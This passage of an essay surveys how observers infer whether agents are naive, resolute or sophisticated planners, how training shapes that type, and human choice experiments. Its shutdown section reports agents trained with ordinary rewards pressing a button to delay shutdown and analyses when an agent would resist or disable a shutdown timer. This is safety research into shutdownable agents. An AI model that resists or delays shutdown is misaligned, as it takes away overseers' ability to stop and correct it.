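The table assumes that the observer knows the agent's rewards and discount function. An observer without that knowledge cannot conclude that an agent is resolute because it buys the ordinary membership and exercises. The agent may re-optimise at each step and be more patient, since an exponential agent with $g$ above about 0.59 makes the same choices. Or it may discount hyperbolically, as before, but value the benefit at 34 instead of 30. Once inside, exercising is then worth $-16 + 34/2 = 1$, so a naive agent exercises too. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will exercise, so it does not need the contract.

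The naive pattern is harder to explain without assuming naivety, because buying a membership and leaving it unused is worse than going home at once, whatever value the agent places on exercise. The alternatives are that the agent made a mistake, learned something at the gym, or enjoys owning a membership. Evans and colleagues build some of these alternatives into their model. Under this model, the walk that ends at the doughnut shop suggests either that the agent is naive or that its choices are very noisy. In the case of the detour, the agent may also have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed.

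The type an observer assumes also affects what the observer infers about the rewards. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, an agent eats doughnuts on two of three occasions. An observer whose model allows for naive and sophisticated agents assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, the observer infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the visit to the café as noise.

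More data of the same kind may not help. In Heidhues and Strack's model, the observer knows the exact probability that the agent completes the task on each day, but not the costs and benefits. They prove that if completion never becomes less likely as the deadline approaches, any degree of present bias can fit the pattern under some distribution of benefits, whether the agent is sophisticated or fully naive. A rush at the deadline may therefore come from procrastination, or from an agent with no present bias that was waiting for a day with a lower cost. In one example, the agent has no present bias, so the true parameter is 1. Assuming the wrong family of distributions gives estimates between 0.561 and 0.819, and some of these wrong models fit almost perfectly.

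The observer can estimate the bias better by also learning each day how much the agent would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. In the same example, five days of such data give almost no information about the bias, but twenty days are enough to estimate it closely, provided the observer already knows that the agent does not otherwise discount the future.

### How much behaviour leaves open

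An observer who knows an agent's type and discount function still cannot fully recover its rewards. Skalse and Abate prove this for agents that choose each action with a probability that increases with its score. The observer can learn more from such an agent than from an agent that always takes the best action, because the exact probabilities show how far apart the scores are. But the observer can infer only the differences between actions in the same state, not the level of the scores in each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the corresponding result for exponential discounting, where the ambiguity remains however rich the data.

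Numbers from the original gym, without the contract, show what this means. Raise the reward for buying from −1 to 19, and lower both rewards inside by 40, so that exercising brings −56 and going home from inside brings −40. From the entrance, a hyperbolic agent halves the later loss of 40, which exactly cancels the gain of 20. Inside, both options lose the same amount. The resolute, naive and sophisticated agents therefore behave just as they did before. But an exponential agent with $g = 0.9$ now values buying and exercising at

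$$19 - 0.9 \times 56 + 0.81 \times 30 = -7.1,$$

instead of 8.9, and stays away from the gym. From the hyperbolic agent's behaviour alone, an observer could not say whether a patient exponential agent with the same rewards ought to join.

Two theorems in Skalse and Abate generalise this. Theorem 8 applies to any two discount functions that differ at some delay that can occur in an episode. There is then an environment in which every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function and different behaviour under the second. Theorem 9 extends this to almost every environment, but requires the two functions to differ in the weight they give a reward one step away relative to an immediate one. Both the observed agent and the agent whose behaviour the observer wants to predict can be resolute, naive or sophisticated. The theorems concern what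 remains unknown about the rewards once the observer has the type and the discount function right, and don't show that one type can imitate another.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not know how the agent chooses its actions. They prove that no policy can be split uniquely into a reward function and a planning method, which turns rewards into actions. Watching the agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity. Preferring simpler explanations does not remove it either, because simplicity cannot distinguish the true split from others that would badly mislead the observer about what the agent wants. They conclude that the observer also needs assumptions that do not come from observation alone.

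Behaviour cannot tell the types apart if the observer places no limits on the possible rewards. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) recalls that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Under that reward all options tie, so every policy counts as resolute, naive and sophisticated at once. The observer can rule this reward out by requiring each choice to be strictly better than the alternatives, but the problem remains if rewards can depend on the whole history. For any policy that does not randomise, the observer can then propose a reward that subtracts 1 each time the agent departs from the policy, which makes following it strictly best at every point. Without discounting, the agent's preferences never reverse, so it is again all three types at once.

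The AI researcher Rohin Shah used a similar observation to argue against the claim that advanced AI systems must appear to maximise some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates his point that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complicated than he did.

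A utility function made to fit one record explains it poorly, because it predicts nothing about other tasks. To refute a type, the observer has to decide which outcomes count as the same in different tasks and assume that the agent ranks them the same way each time.

### Choices from several menus

Echenique and Tserenjigmid work out what an observer can conclude under such an assumption. They consider an agent that makes two choices in sequence, from several different sets of options. The observer sees both choices but not the plan. The rewards and discount function can be anything, as long as the earlier and later selves each have a fixed ranking of the outcomes and every choice is the unique best one.

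A choice between two gyms shows how behaviour can tell the types apart. North and South both offer yoga, weights and swimming, but North's pool is shut on one occasion and South's on another. Suppose that each time the agent joins the gym with the shut pool and then does yoga. A naive agent joins the gym that offers the plan it currently likes best. To behave this way, it would have to prefer yoga or weights at North to everything at South, and also prefer yoga or weights at South to everything at North. These preferences contradict each other, so the agent cannot be naive. The same reasoning rules out a resolute agent, which also chooses a gym for the plan it likes best. A sophisticated agent could behave this way if it knew that it would swim wherever the pool was open, and wanted to avoid that.

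Suppose instead that the agent always joins the gym with the open pool, and again does yoga. This rules out a sophisticated agent. The agent did yoga at South when it could have swum there, so it would also do yoga at South with the pool shut, and the same goes for North. A sophisticated agent would therefore have foreseen yoga at either gym on both occasions, so its preference would not have switched from South to North. A naive agent could behave this way, because it can join each time intending to swim. A resolute agent with that intention would have swum.

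Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the first choice differs in every observation, choices that avoid the first kind of contradiction fit some naive agent, and choices that avoid the second kind fit some sophisticated agent. Many records will avoid both kinds, so we can't use them to tell whether the agent is naive or sophisticated.

A single observation reveals much less. Blow, Browning and Crawford developed an earlier test of whether one household's spending over time fits a sophisticated consumer with a present bias. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that over three periods, if prices fall by a smaller proportion the second time than the first, any pattern with some spending in each period passes. They also find data that pass even though no such consumer could have produced them.

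These refutations are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which allows any planning method. Echenique and Tserenjigmid compare a few specified methods and assume the agent's rankings stay the same across menus. If the agent likes North better on some days than on others, neither contradiction follows.

### The same state, reached in different ways

The menu test requires the agent to have fixed preferences over outcomes, but the observer does not need to know them. A same-state comparison does not require this knowledge either, and it tests more directly whether an agent keeps its plans. It compares the agent's choices at one decision point after different histories, or when the agent starts there with no history.

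In one gym condition, the agent buys the membership at the entrance and walks in. In the other, it starts the episode inside with the membership already paid. A resolute agent exercises if it bought the membership as part of its own plan, but goes home if it started inside.

An agent that re-optimises from the present makes the same choice in both conditions if its rewards depend only on the present state and on what it does from there. This holds for any discount function that restarts at each step. The exponential agent with $g = 0.9$, which values exercising at $-16 + 27 = 11$ in both conditions, and the hyperbolic agent that values the benefit at 34 both exercise in each condition. The contract could not exclude these two agents, but the comparison does, even if the observer doesn't know the rewards. The test should avoid ties, such as with a benefit of 32, because even a sophisticated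 policy may then pick one option after a purchase and the other after a fresh start.

The comparison cannot detect anything if an agent's policy depends only on the present state, because the agent then exercises with the same probability however it reached that state. For the same reason, some tasks have no resolute policy of this kind (Skalse and Abate, Proposition 2).

An agent that makes the same choice in both conditions could be either type. If it exercises in both, it may be re-optimising with rewards that favour exercise. It may instead be a memoryless network that learned to complete the best plan from the entrance, and that exercises after a fresh start only because it cannot tell a fresh start from an arrival via the entrance.

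If the agent exercises only when it has come from the entrance, its choice depends on its history or on the time. This does not show that it kept a plan, because it may have learned something on the way, such as how crowded the gym was, and re-optimised with better information. A careful comparison gives the agent the same information in both conditions, which is harder to do with real systems than in a decision tree.

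Sunk costs are another possible explanation. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) models an agent that has a present bias and also hates to waste what it has already spent. If it gives up, it feels a penalty equal to a fixed multiple of its past costs. In the paper's gym example, a sophisticated agent of this kind buys a deluxe membership for 4 instead of a basic one for 1. It pays more because it expects the fear of wasting the larger sum to get it to the class, even though the deluxe membership does not force it to attend.

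Suppose the agent that dislikes waste has a multiple of 1.5 in the hyperbolic gym. After paying 1 for the membership, it scores going home at −1.5 and exercising at −1, so it exercises. If it starts inside without having paid, it scores going home at 0 and leaves. It makes the same choices as the resolute agent in both cases, even though it re-optimises each time. Their choices would differ if the membership were free. The resolute agent's plan would then be worth 2 from the entrance, and it would still exercise. The agent that dislikes waste would go home because it had spent nothing.

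Removing the fee does not rule out preferences that depend on the past in other ways. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) formally models agents that can value the same future differently after a traumatic history than after an elating one. Such an agent may exercise only after a purchase because the purchase changed what it wants, even if it gives no weight to what it wanted before.

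Rewards that change with time raise a similar problem because, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, they allow ambiguity at every step. In the gym, they can reproduce the resolute agent exactly. Consider an agent that does not discount, but whose rewards shrink from full size at the start of the episode to half size one step later and a third two steps later. At the entrance, it values buying and exercising at $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$. After the purchase, it values exercising at $-8 + 10 = 2$. If the episode begins inside, it values exercising at $-16 + 15 = -1$. Its scores match the resolute agent's here and in every other task, because multiplying each reward by $d(t)$ has the same effect whether the factor comes from the agent's discounting or from the rewards themselves.

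No test of choices can separate these two descriptions, but an observer can compare how many assumptions each needs when the task changes. If the gym doubles its fee or adds a contract, the resolute description predicts the new choices from the same discount function. To use the other description, the observer has to assume that the new rewards also happen to shrink to a half and then to a third.

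## Which type of agent training should produce

Different training methods favour different types of agent, so when an agent's choices fit several types, knowing how it was trained can help narrow them down. In the gym example, the training method determines the probability $p$ that the agent buys a membership at the entrance and the probability $q$ that it exercises once inside. The rewards and hyperbolic weights are the same as before.

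### Training on whole episodes

A policy-gradient method runs many episodes and adjusts the whole policy in whatever direction raises the average return. If it discounts every reward from the start of the episode, exercising and its benefit together add 2, so the average return is

$$J = p\,(2q - 1).$$

Raising $q$ increases $J$ at rate $2p$, so training makes exercise more likely as long as the agent sometimes buys. Raising $p$ increases $J$ only if $q$ is above one half. An agent that starts with both probabilities at one half therefore becomes more likely to exercise, then more likely to buy, and ends up resolute.

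This assumes that the agent tries the right actions often enough. If $q$ starts at 0.05, buying loses 0.9 on average, so the agent buys less often and has fewer chances to learn that exercising is worthwhile. If training stops at that point, the agent goes home at once and looks like a sophisticated or myopic agent.

The policy must also be able to represent resolute behaviour, which a network without memory cannot do if some training episodes begin with the membership already paid for. If a share $f$ of episodes begin this way, buying and always exercising earns an average of $(1-f) - f = 1 - 2f$, while never buying and never exercising earns 0. The best network without memory therefore always exercises if $f$ is below one half and never exercises if $f$ is above it.

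Finally, the result depends on the point from which rewards are discounted. Some implementations credit each action with the rewards that follow it, discounted from that action instead of from the start of the episode. With exponential discounting, this changes only the size of each adjustment. In the gym example, it reverses the direction. Exercising scores −1 under this method, so $q$ falls, and once $q$ is below one half, $p$ falls too. The agent ends up going home at once, as a sophisticated agent would.

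The same distinction applies when attitudes to risk cause the reversal. The earlier agent, which overweights small probabilities, may reach a choice between a sure 3,000 and a gamble on 4,000. It learns to gamble if training scores the distribution of results over whole episodes, but to take the sure sum if training scores the later choice by itself. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou note that subtracting a variance penalty from the average return can also cause reversals, because variance is not linear in the probabilities.

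### Improving one choice at a time

Other methods estimate the value of each action in each state, given what the agent does afterwards, and shift the policy towards the better action. If the estimates discount from the present state, a policy that no such shift can improve is sophisticated by definition. In the gym example, the agent first learns to go home once inside, then learns that buying only loses the fee.

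The estimates are harder to compute with hyperbolic discounting. Ordinary methods store one value for each state and calculate an action's score from its immediate reward and the stored value of the next state. Skalse and Abate point out that naive and sophisticated scores generally cannot be calculated this way. For example, exercising is worth −1 inside the gym but contributes 2 when valued from the entrance. A single immediate reward of −1 inside the gym would contribute −0.5 from the entrance. The stored value would be −1 in both cases, so the contribution cannot be calculated from it alone.

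One way round this uses the identity

$$\frac{1}{1+t} = \int_0^1 g^t\,dg,$$

which expresses the hyperbolic weight as an average of exponential weights over all values of $g$. A program can learn a separate set of exponential values for each of many values of $g$ and average them. The type this produces depends on what each set assumes about later actions. If every set assumes the action the agent will really take, the method favours a sophisticated agent. But each set might instead assume whichever later action is best for its own $g$. Sets with $g$ above 8/15 then count on exercising, while the others count on going home. Their average score for buying is about 1.76, more than any single plan is worth, so the agent buys. Once inside, the average score for exercising is −1, and it goes home. The agent behaves naively even though it never searches for a plan.

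### From naive to sophisticated in rounds

Hu and Zhou describe a procedure that turns a naive agent into a sophisticated one in optimal stopping problems, where the agent decides at each step whether to stop or continue. The agent first observes what it actually does at every step. It then recalculates its best action at each step, assuming its later behaviour will stay as observed. It repeats the process with the resulting behaviour until nothing changes.

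Suppose an agent has from Monday to Saturday to do a task that takes 1.5 units of effort. The reward, which always comes after the day the task is done, is 10 for doing the task on Monday and falls by 1 with each day of delay. The agent halves the weight of everything except today's effort. On Monday, doing the task at once is worth $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$, doing it on Tuesday is worth $(9-1.5)/2 = 3.75$, and doing it on Wednesday is worth 3.25. The agent therefore prefers waiting one day to acting at once, but prefers acting at once to waiting two days, and the same holds on later days.

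A naive agent keeps postponing the task until Saturday. In the first round, it observes this and decides to work at once on any day up to Thursday, because Saturday is too far off, so it now works on Monday. In the second round, it sees on Monday that it would work on Tuesday anyway, so it waits. It waits on Tuesday and Wednesday for the same reason, and works on Thursday. After the third round it works on Monday again, and after the fourth it works on Tuesday, which is the sophisticated answer. Its choice on Monday can therefore move away from the sophisticated answer between rounds, even while its later choices are becoming correct.

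If the last possible step is $T$, the procedure needs at most $T-1$ rounds. The agent must stop at $T$, so its choice at $T-1$ is already correct, and each round corrects at least one earlier step. For tasks like this one, Hu and Zhou give the number of rounds as

$$2\left(\left\lceil \frac{T+1}{r} \right\rceil - 1\right),$$

where $r$ is the shortest delay the agent would refuse, and the brackets mean rounding up. Counting Monday as step 0, $T$ is 5 and $r$ is 2, which gives four rounds. The formula can overstate the number: for $T = 2$ and $r = 2$ it gives two, although one is enough.

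Hu and Zhou also study rewards that arrive as soon as the agent stops and grow if it waits. For an agent that is biased enough to stop early but not at once, the procedure makes the stopping point earlier and earlier until the agent takes the smallest reward at the first step. Becoming sophisticated makes this agent worse off by any standard that values a larger reward over a slightly earlier one.

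In two gambling examples with five periods, the procedure takes two rounds when the agent distorts probabilities strongly and one when it distorts them mildly. Hu and Zhou attribute the difference to the distortion, but the second example also changes how the agent values larger gains and losses, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. These counts also do not predict how long reinforcement learning would take, because each round computes the best response exactly on a known decision tree, while a learning agent might need thousands of episodes to estimate it.

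### Searching at every step, and imitating people

A program that searches for the best plan at every step can be naive, resolute or sophisticated. It is naive if it restarts its discounting at each search and assumes that it will finish the plan it finds. It is resolute if it keeps discounting from the start of the episode, and sophisticated if it predicts the results of its own later searches.

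Imitation does not favour any one type of agent. The result depends on the mixture of types in the data and on how much information the model's input gives about each person's type. Suppose a network learns to imitate 100 people, of whom 50 are resolute, 30 naive and 20 sophisticated. The resolute and naive people buy a membership, but only the resolute ones exercise. A network with no memory therefore learns to buy 80% of the time and, after buying, to exercise 62.5% of the time. None of the people behaves like this, because each buyer either always or never exercises. A language model could imitate each person more accurately if its context showed that person's type.

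### One reward at the end

Suppose a language-model agent gets a single reward at the end of each task, for example for code that passes its tests, and training applies no discounting. This objective, like exponential discounting, creates no preference reversal, so the same policy would be optimal for resolute, naive and sophisticated agents. Even hyperbolic discounting creates no reversal if every episode has the same length, because at any step it multiplies all the possible final rewards by the same weight.

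If such an agent keeps to a written plan after a better option appears, the behaviour must have another cause. The model may have learned from human text that people who write lists usually follow them. The plan may also contain the results of work the agent would otherwise have to repeat, so even an agent that re-optimises has a reason to consult it. Or training may not have gone far enough to remove an early habit.

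Applying this argument to a particular model requires knowing how its developers rewarded it. Without discounting, a fixed penalty for each step would not create a reversal, because the remaining penalties count the same from every point. But if another model scores the full record of the agent's work higher when the actions match the plan, following the plan is part of what training rewards. An agent that re-optimises would follow the plan for that reason.

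### Gaps in preferences and the money pump

The types also differ in how they handle options that an agent cannot rank. Suppose an agent prefers a seaside holiday with breakfast (A) to the same holiday without breakfast (A-minus), but has no preference between a mountain holiday (B) and either of them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, distinguish this pattern, called a preferential gap, from indifference. An agent indifferent between A and B would prefer B to anything worse than A, including A-minus. An agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference after one option is made slightly better or worse.

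Gaps expose the agent to a money pump. If it starts with A, it may trade A for B, because it has no preference between them. It may then trade B for A-minus for the same reason, which leaves it with a holiday it ranks below A. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference, this happens a quarter of the time.

As in other money pumps, a resolute agent avoids the loss by keeping to its plan, because it would never plan to end with A-minus when it could keep A.

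An agent can also avoid the loss without a plan if it remembers which options it has turned down and never takes anything it ranks below one of them. After giving up A for B, it refuses A-minus because it could have kept A. If it had received B as a gift, it might still accept A-minus. A same-state comparison would show this difference, but not whether the agent was remembering a plan or a rejected option.

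A sophisticated agent may trade A for B even though it knows it might then trade B for A-minus, because it may have no preference between keeping A and getting B or A-minus at random. A network with no memory can't tell whether it traded for B or was given it, so it can hold on to B only by refusing A-minus every time it has B. Its choices then show a preference for B over A-minus, so it has avoided the loss by no longer having a preferential gap between the two.

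### Thornley's shutdown proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes using such gaps to train agents that do not resist shutdown. The agent should have preferences between runs that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but none between runs of different lengths. For example, it should prefer a long run with two coins to a long run with one, but have no preference between either long run and a short run with one coin. Indifference would not be enough, because an agent that was indifferent between a short and a long run with one coin each would prefer a long run with two coins to the short run, and so would have a reason to delay shutdown.

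Thornley and his co-authors define preference by behaviour: an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. To train random choice, they have the agent play the same small game many times in a series, with no way to tell which game in the series it is playing. In game $i$, a coin worth $c$ brings the reward

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

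where $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. In the eleventh game, a coin brings 0.59 times its normal reward on a long run and 1.69 times on a short one.

An agent that could remember earlier games would alternate between the lengths. Without that memory, its best policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible in whichever run it chooses. Thornley and his co-authors prove that this holds for any series of more than one game. They train with a policy-gradient method because standard methods that learn action values cannot learn to choose at random.

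The main test uses a grid with three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A game lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. Ten agents trained with ordinary rewards learned to press the button almost every time and then collect the coin worth 3. Ten agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. The randomness of the choice between game lengths, measured from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split), averaged 0.99 for the new agents and 0.20 for the ordinary ones. The new agents collected 90% of what was available in a game of the chosen length, and the ordinary agents 94%. Both groups took about the same number of games to learn to collect coins.

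In another grid, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by $m$ and varied the value of the coin at one length from 0.01 to 100 times that of the coin at the other. The randomness score stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time reaches it.

The experiments trained a separate agent for each grid, so no single agent showed the full pattern of preferences that makes up a gap. The agents were also lookup tables instead of neural networks. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Cullen and colleagues have since trained deep reinforcement-learning agents with this kind of reward, which also came close to the best possible scores in small grids.

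### What the proposal assumes about later choices

Thornley and colleagues address the worry that an agent that delays shutdown half the time is unsafe. They argue that in the real world an agent chooses between actions that make different run lengths more or less likely, and that resisting shutdown uses resources. Suppose allowing shutdown gives a 90% chance of a short run with 2 coins and a 10% chance of a long run with 5. Resisting reverses the odds but costs one coin either way. Resisting brings 3.7 coins on average and allowing shutdown 2.3, so an agent that maximises its average coins resists. The agent that Thornley wants compares the actions separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown brings 2 coins instead of 1 in a short run and 5 instead of 4 in a long one, so this agent allows shutdown.

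To behave this way, an agent that chooses randomly in the grid must also be unwilling to give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent without this attitude to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training for competence to remove such waste, but call their fuller argument "somewhat speculative" and plan to test whether language-model agents meet its conditions. The argument also requires that, for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it could lead to the same run lengths, is at least as good for each length, and is better for at least one.

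Repeated choices create a further difficulty when resisting shutdown carries no penalty. Suppose an agent can permanently disable a shutdown timer at any of ten steps. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, the chance that it never disables the timer is only 1 in 1,024. To make the short and long runs equally likely, it has to either toss once and keep to the result, or disable the timer with a probability of about 7% at each step. Rewards based on the length of the whole run could teach either solution. But an agent that tossed once and remembered the result would still be neutral if it later had a hundred opportunities, while one that had learned the 7% rule would not.

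The money pump applies here too. An agent heading for a long run with two coins might switch to a short run with one coin, then to a long run with one coin. It has no preference between the two options at either switch, but it ends up with one coin fewer in a run of the original length. It would avoid this if it remembered its plan or the run it gave up.

Thornley's earlier theorem about why shutdown is hard shows that agents with complete preferences will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button. The theorem makes a different assumption about later choices. As Thorstad points out, it assumes that the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it works backwards from its predicted later choices.

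### Objections and replies

Thorstad's main objection to the proposal is how much a neutral agent can give up. Pressing a button might let the agent collect far more coins, but it would still press the button only half the time, and the number of coins it gives up has no upper limit. The loss is limited as a share of the total, however. With two possible lengths and no negative rewards, an agent that chooses evenly between the lengths and does its best at each gets at least half of the maximum. With ten lengths, it is guaranteed only a tenth.

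The usefulness score does not show this loss because it compares the coins the agent collects only with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because counting all the coins would reward a preference for longer runs, and that preference might lead an advanced agent to resist shutdown.

Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary, because a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences has reason to comply, just as a dog drops food it would rather eat when told to. Thornley and colleagues object to a related proposal, in which the agent is uncertain about its goal and treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence about what people want. The agent must already have the goal of satisfying the user, so the proposal seems to require solving the problem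 of giving AI systems the right goals. They intend neutrality as a safeguard in case training produces the wrong goals. They concede that training neutrality might fail for the same reasons, but expect it to be easier because neutrality is simpler than the full set of goals people would want an agent to have.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with a model of an AI system that assists a human. It attaches an instruction to shut down or continue to each possible act and requires that preferences between acts not depend on preferences about the instruction. In that model, whether the system should shut down depends on the human's instruction rather than on a learned lack of preference between run lengths.

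## Experiments on people choosing under risk and ambiguity

Economists have to infer a person's type from choices, because there is no record of how a person was rewarded like the one a developer has for a trained network. They could use delayed rewards, as in the gym example, but risk is more convenient in a laboratory because it can reverse a preference within a single session.

In the basic design, participants make a decision, a chance move follows, and they then make another decision. In an example from *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007), a participant has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, and otherwise gets nothing. As in the earlier probability-weighting example, someone may plan to gamble but prefer the £30 when they reach the choice. The final choice alone does not reveal the plan, and the experiments differ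 mainly in how they try to identify it.

### Comparing groups, or asking for the plan

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave different groups different versions of one gamble. One group made a plan for the whole problem, another made a binding choice before the chance event, and another chose after it. The plan and the binding choice differ only in how the problem is described, while the binding choice and the later one differ only in timing. Hey and Lotito report that the groups chose differently. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2016) lists the experiment among the early evidence that people violate dynamic consistency.

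This method avoids making people feel bound by a plan they stated earlier, but it gives only group averages. Suppose 60% of one group commit themselves to the gamble in advance, but only 40% of another group gamble when they choose at the time. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least a fifth of people choose differently depending on the timing. The figures would not show whether those people foresaw the change, so they could be naive or sophisticated.

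Busemeyer and colleagues (2000) compared planned choices with final ones in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*. Georgalos counts this experiment too as evidence against dynamic consistency. Hey and Lotito point out that it lacked the kind of payment economists use to motivate careful choices.

Hey and Lotito also explain why they did not ask participants for plans in their experiment. Participants who don't have to carry out a stated plan have no incentive to report it honestly. Asking may also lead participants to think they should plan, when they would otherwise have made each choice only when they reached it. If the experimenter enforces the stated plan, participants make no later choices to observe, and their problem becomes one of committing in advance.

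Noise in people's answers also makes reversals harder to detect. According to Hey and Lotito, people who answer the same question twice in an experiment give different answers about 25% to 35% of the time. A similar share of plans and final choices could therefore disagree even if nobody's preferences had reversed. To show a reversal, an experimenter needs more mismatches than repetition alone would produce, or mismatches mostly in one direction, such as from gambling to safety.

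### Adding valuations to choices

Hey and Lotito avoided the problem by also asking participants how much they valued each decision tree. One of the trees has the same structure as McClennen's lottery example. Before the chance move, the participant can exchange the decision problem above for a 25% chance of £31, with £1 otherwise. If preferences reverse as they do in McClennen's example, a sophisticated participant accepts this offer. Naive and resolute participants decline it, and only the resolute ones gamble if they reach the later choice.

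People's valuations provide separate evidence of their type. A naive or resolute person values this tree at what the plan to gamble is worth to her, because she expects to carry it out. A sophisticated person values it only at what the offer is worth. In another tree, people make a single choice at the start between the offer, the plan to gamble and the plan to take the £30. All three types can secure the gamble there, so they value that tree equally. A sophisticated person should therefore bid less for the step-by-step tree than for the single choice, while the other types should bid the same for both.

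Hey and Lotito gave fifty students at the University of York twelve decision trees, in three sets of four with different prizes and probabilities. The students worked in groups of five and had 15 minutes to study each set, practise on it and enter their bids. They then played through all the trees. At the end, a random draw selected one tree, and the highest bidder in each group paid the second-highest bid and received whatever she had won in that tree. Everyone also got £20 for taking part. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what a tree is worth to you. But the incentive to choose carefully was weak, because each participant's decisions in a given tree had on average only a 1 in 60 chance of affecting anyone's pay. Hey and Lotito also fixed the supposedly random moves so that they could observe later choices, which they concede was a deception.

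Each participant provided twelve bids and twelve sets of decisions. The researchers fitted each type to each participant's data with four combinations of a utility function and a probability-weighting function, assuming that people value every lottery with a random error. For each participant, they kept the combination that fitted best on average across the types, then chose the type with the highest likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the observed data.

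This method classified 25 participants as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 participants whose probability weighting differed significantly from expected utility, and whose preferences could therefore reverse, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

Some of these classifications are weak. If the three types are assumed equally likely at the start, one participant has a 63% probability of being naive, 31% of being sophisticated and 6% of being resolute under one of the combinations. A count of types would include her as naive. Two of the 50 participants would change type under a different but plausible choice of utility and weighting functions.

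The number of resolute participants surprised Hey and Lotito, who had expected people to find resolute choice difficult. They suggest that 15 minutes of study and practice gave people time to work out a strategy and decide to keep to it. If so, some participants may have been resolute only because the experiment gave them that time.

### How an allocation becomes a type

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task that yields more information per decision. A participant divides €40 between Left and Right. Chance selects one side, and the money on the other side is lost. The participant then divides what remains between a new Left and Right, chance again selects one side, and the amount on that side is the payoff. The participant knows all the probabilities from the start.

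To predict how each type divides the money, one first needs a model of its preferences. Hey and Panaccione assume that people weight probabilities by the formula given earlier, with an exponent $\gamma$ that varies from person to person. They also assume a utility function under which the best amount for option $i$, when all the amounts differ, is

$$m_i = m\,\frac{v_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j v_j^{\,r}},$$

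where $m$ is the sum to divide, $v_i$ is the decision weight on option $i$, and $r$ measures tolerance for risk. With two options, the one that gets more money has weight $w(p)$ and the other has $1-w(p)$. If the formula would then give less money to the option that is supposed to get more, an even split is best.

Suppose a person with $r = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.6$ faces a problem in which chance moves twice. The first move is Left with probability 60%. The second is Left with probability 80% if the first was Left, and 60% if it was Right.

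A resolute person plans for the four final outcomes together. The chance of Left twice is 48%, which has a decision weight of about 0.406. The best plan puts equal amounts on the other three outcomes, so each gets a third of the remaining weight, or 0.198. Squaring the weights and dividing €40 in proportion gives €23.32 for Left twice and €5.56 for each of the others. She therefore first puts $23.32 + 5.56 = 28.88$ euros on Left. If chance moves Left, she puts €23.32 of this on Left again.

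A naive person makes the same plan and the same first division, but after a move to the Left she solves the problem again. The 80% chance now has a weight of 0.599 and the 20% chance a weight of 0.401. She divides the money in proportion to the squares of these weights, so 69% of it, or €19.93, goes to Left.

A myopic person treats the first chance move as the last. She gives the 60% chance a weight of only 0.467, so she splits the €40 evenly. A sophisticated person knows that she will later put 69% on Left if chance moves Left and split the money evenly if it moves Right, so her best first division puts €24.69 on Left.

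| Type | On Left at first | On Left again, after a move Left | On Left, after a move Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | €5.56 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | €5.56 |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | €7.65 |
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | €10.00 |

If chance moves Right in this problem, the resolute and naive people behave the same way throughout. A single problem may therefore not show whether someone keeps to a plan, which is one reason for using 27 problems with different probabilities.

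In practice, the experimenters don't know $r$ or $\gamma$, and people do not choose exactly what any formula predicts. For each type, Hey and Panaccione assume that the share of the money a person puts on Left varies randomly around the predicted share $R$, with variance

$$\frac{R(1-R)}{s}.$$

A higher $s$ means more precise choices. A program then searches for the values of $r$, $\gamma$ and $s$ that maximise the joint probability of the person's divisions, assuming she is resolute. It repeats the search for the other three types and selects the type with the highest likelihood.

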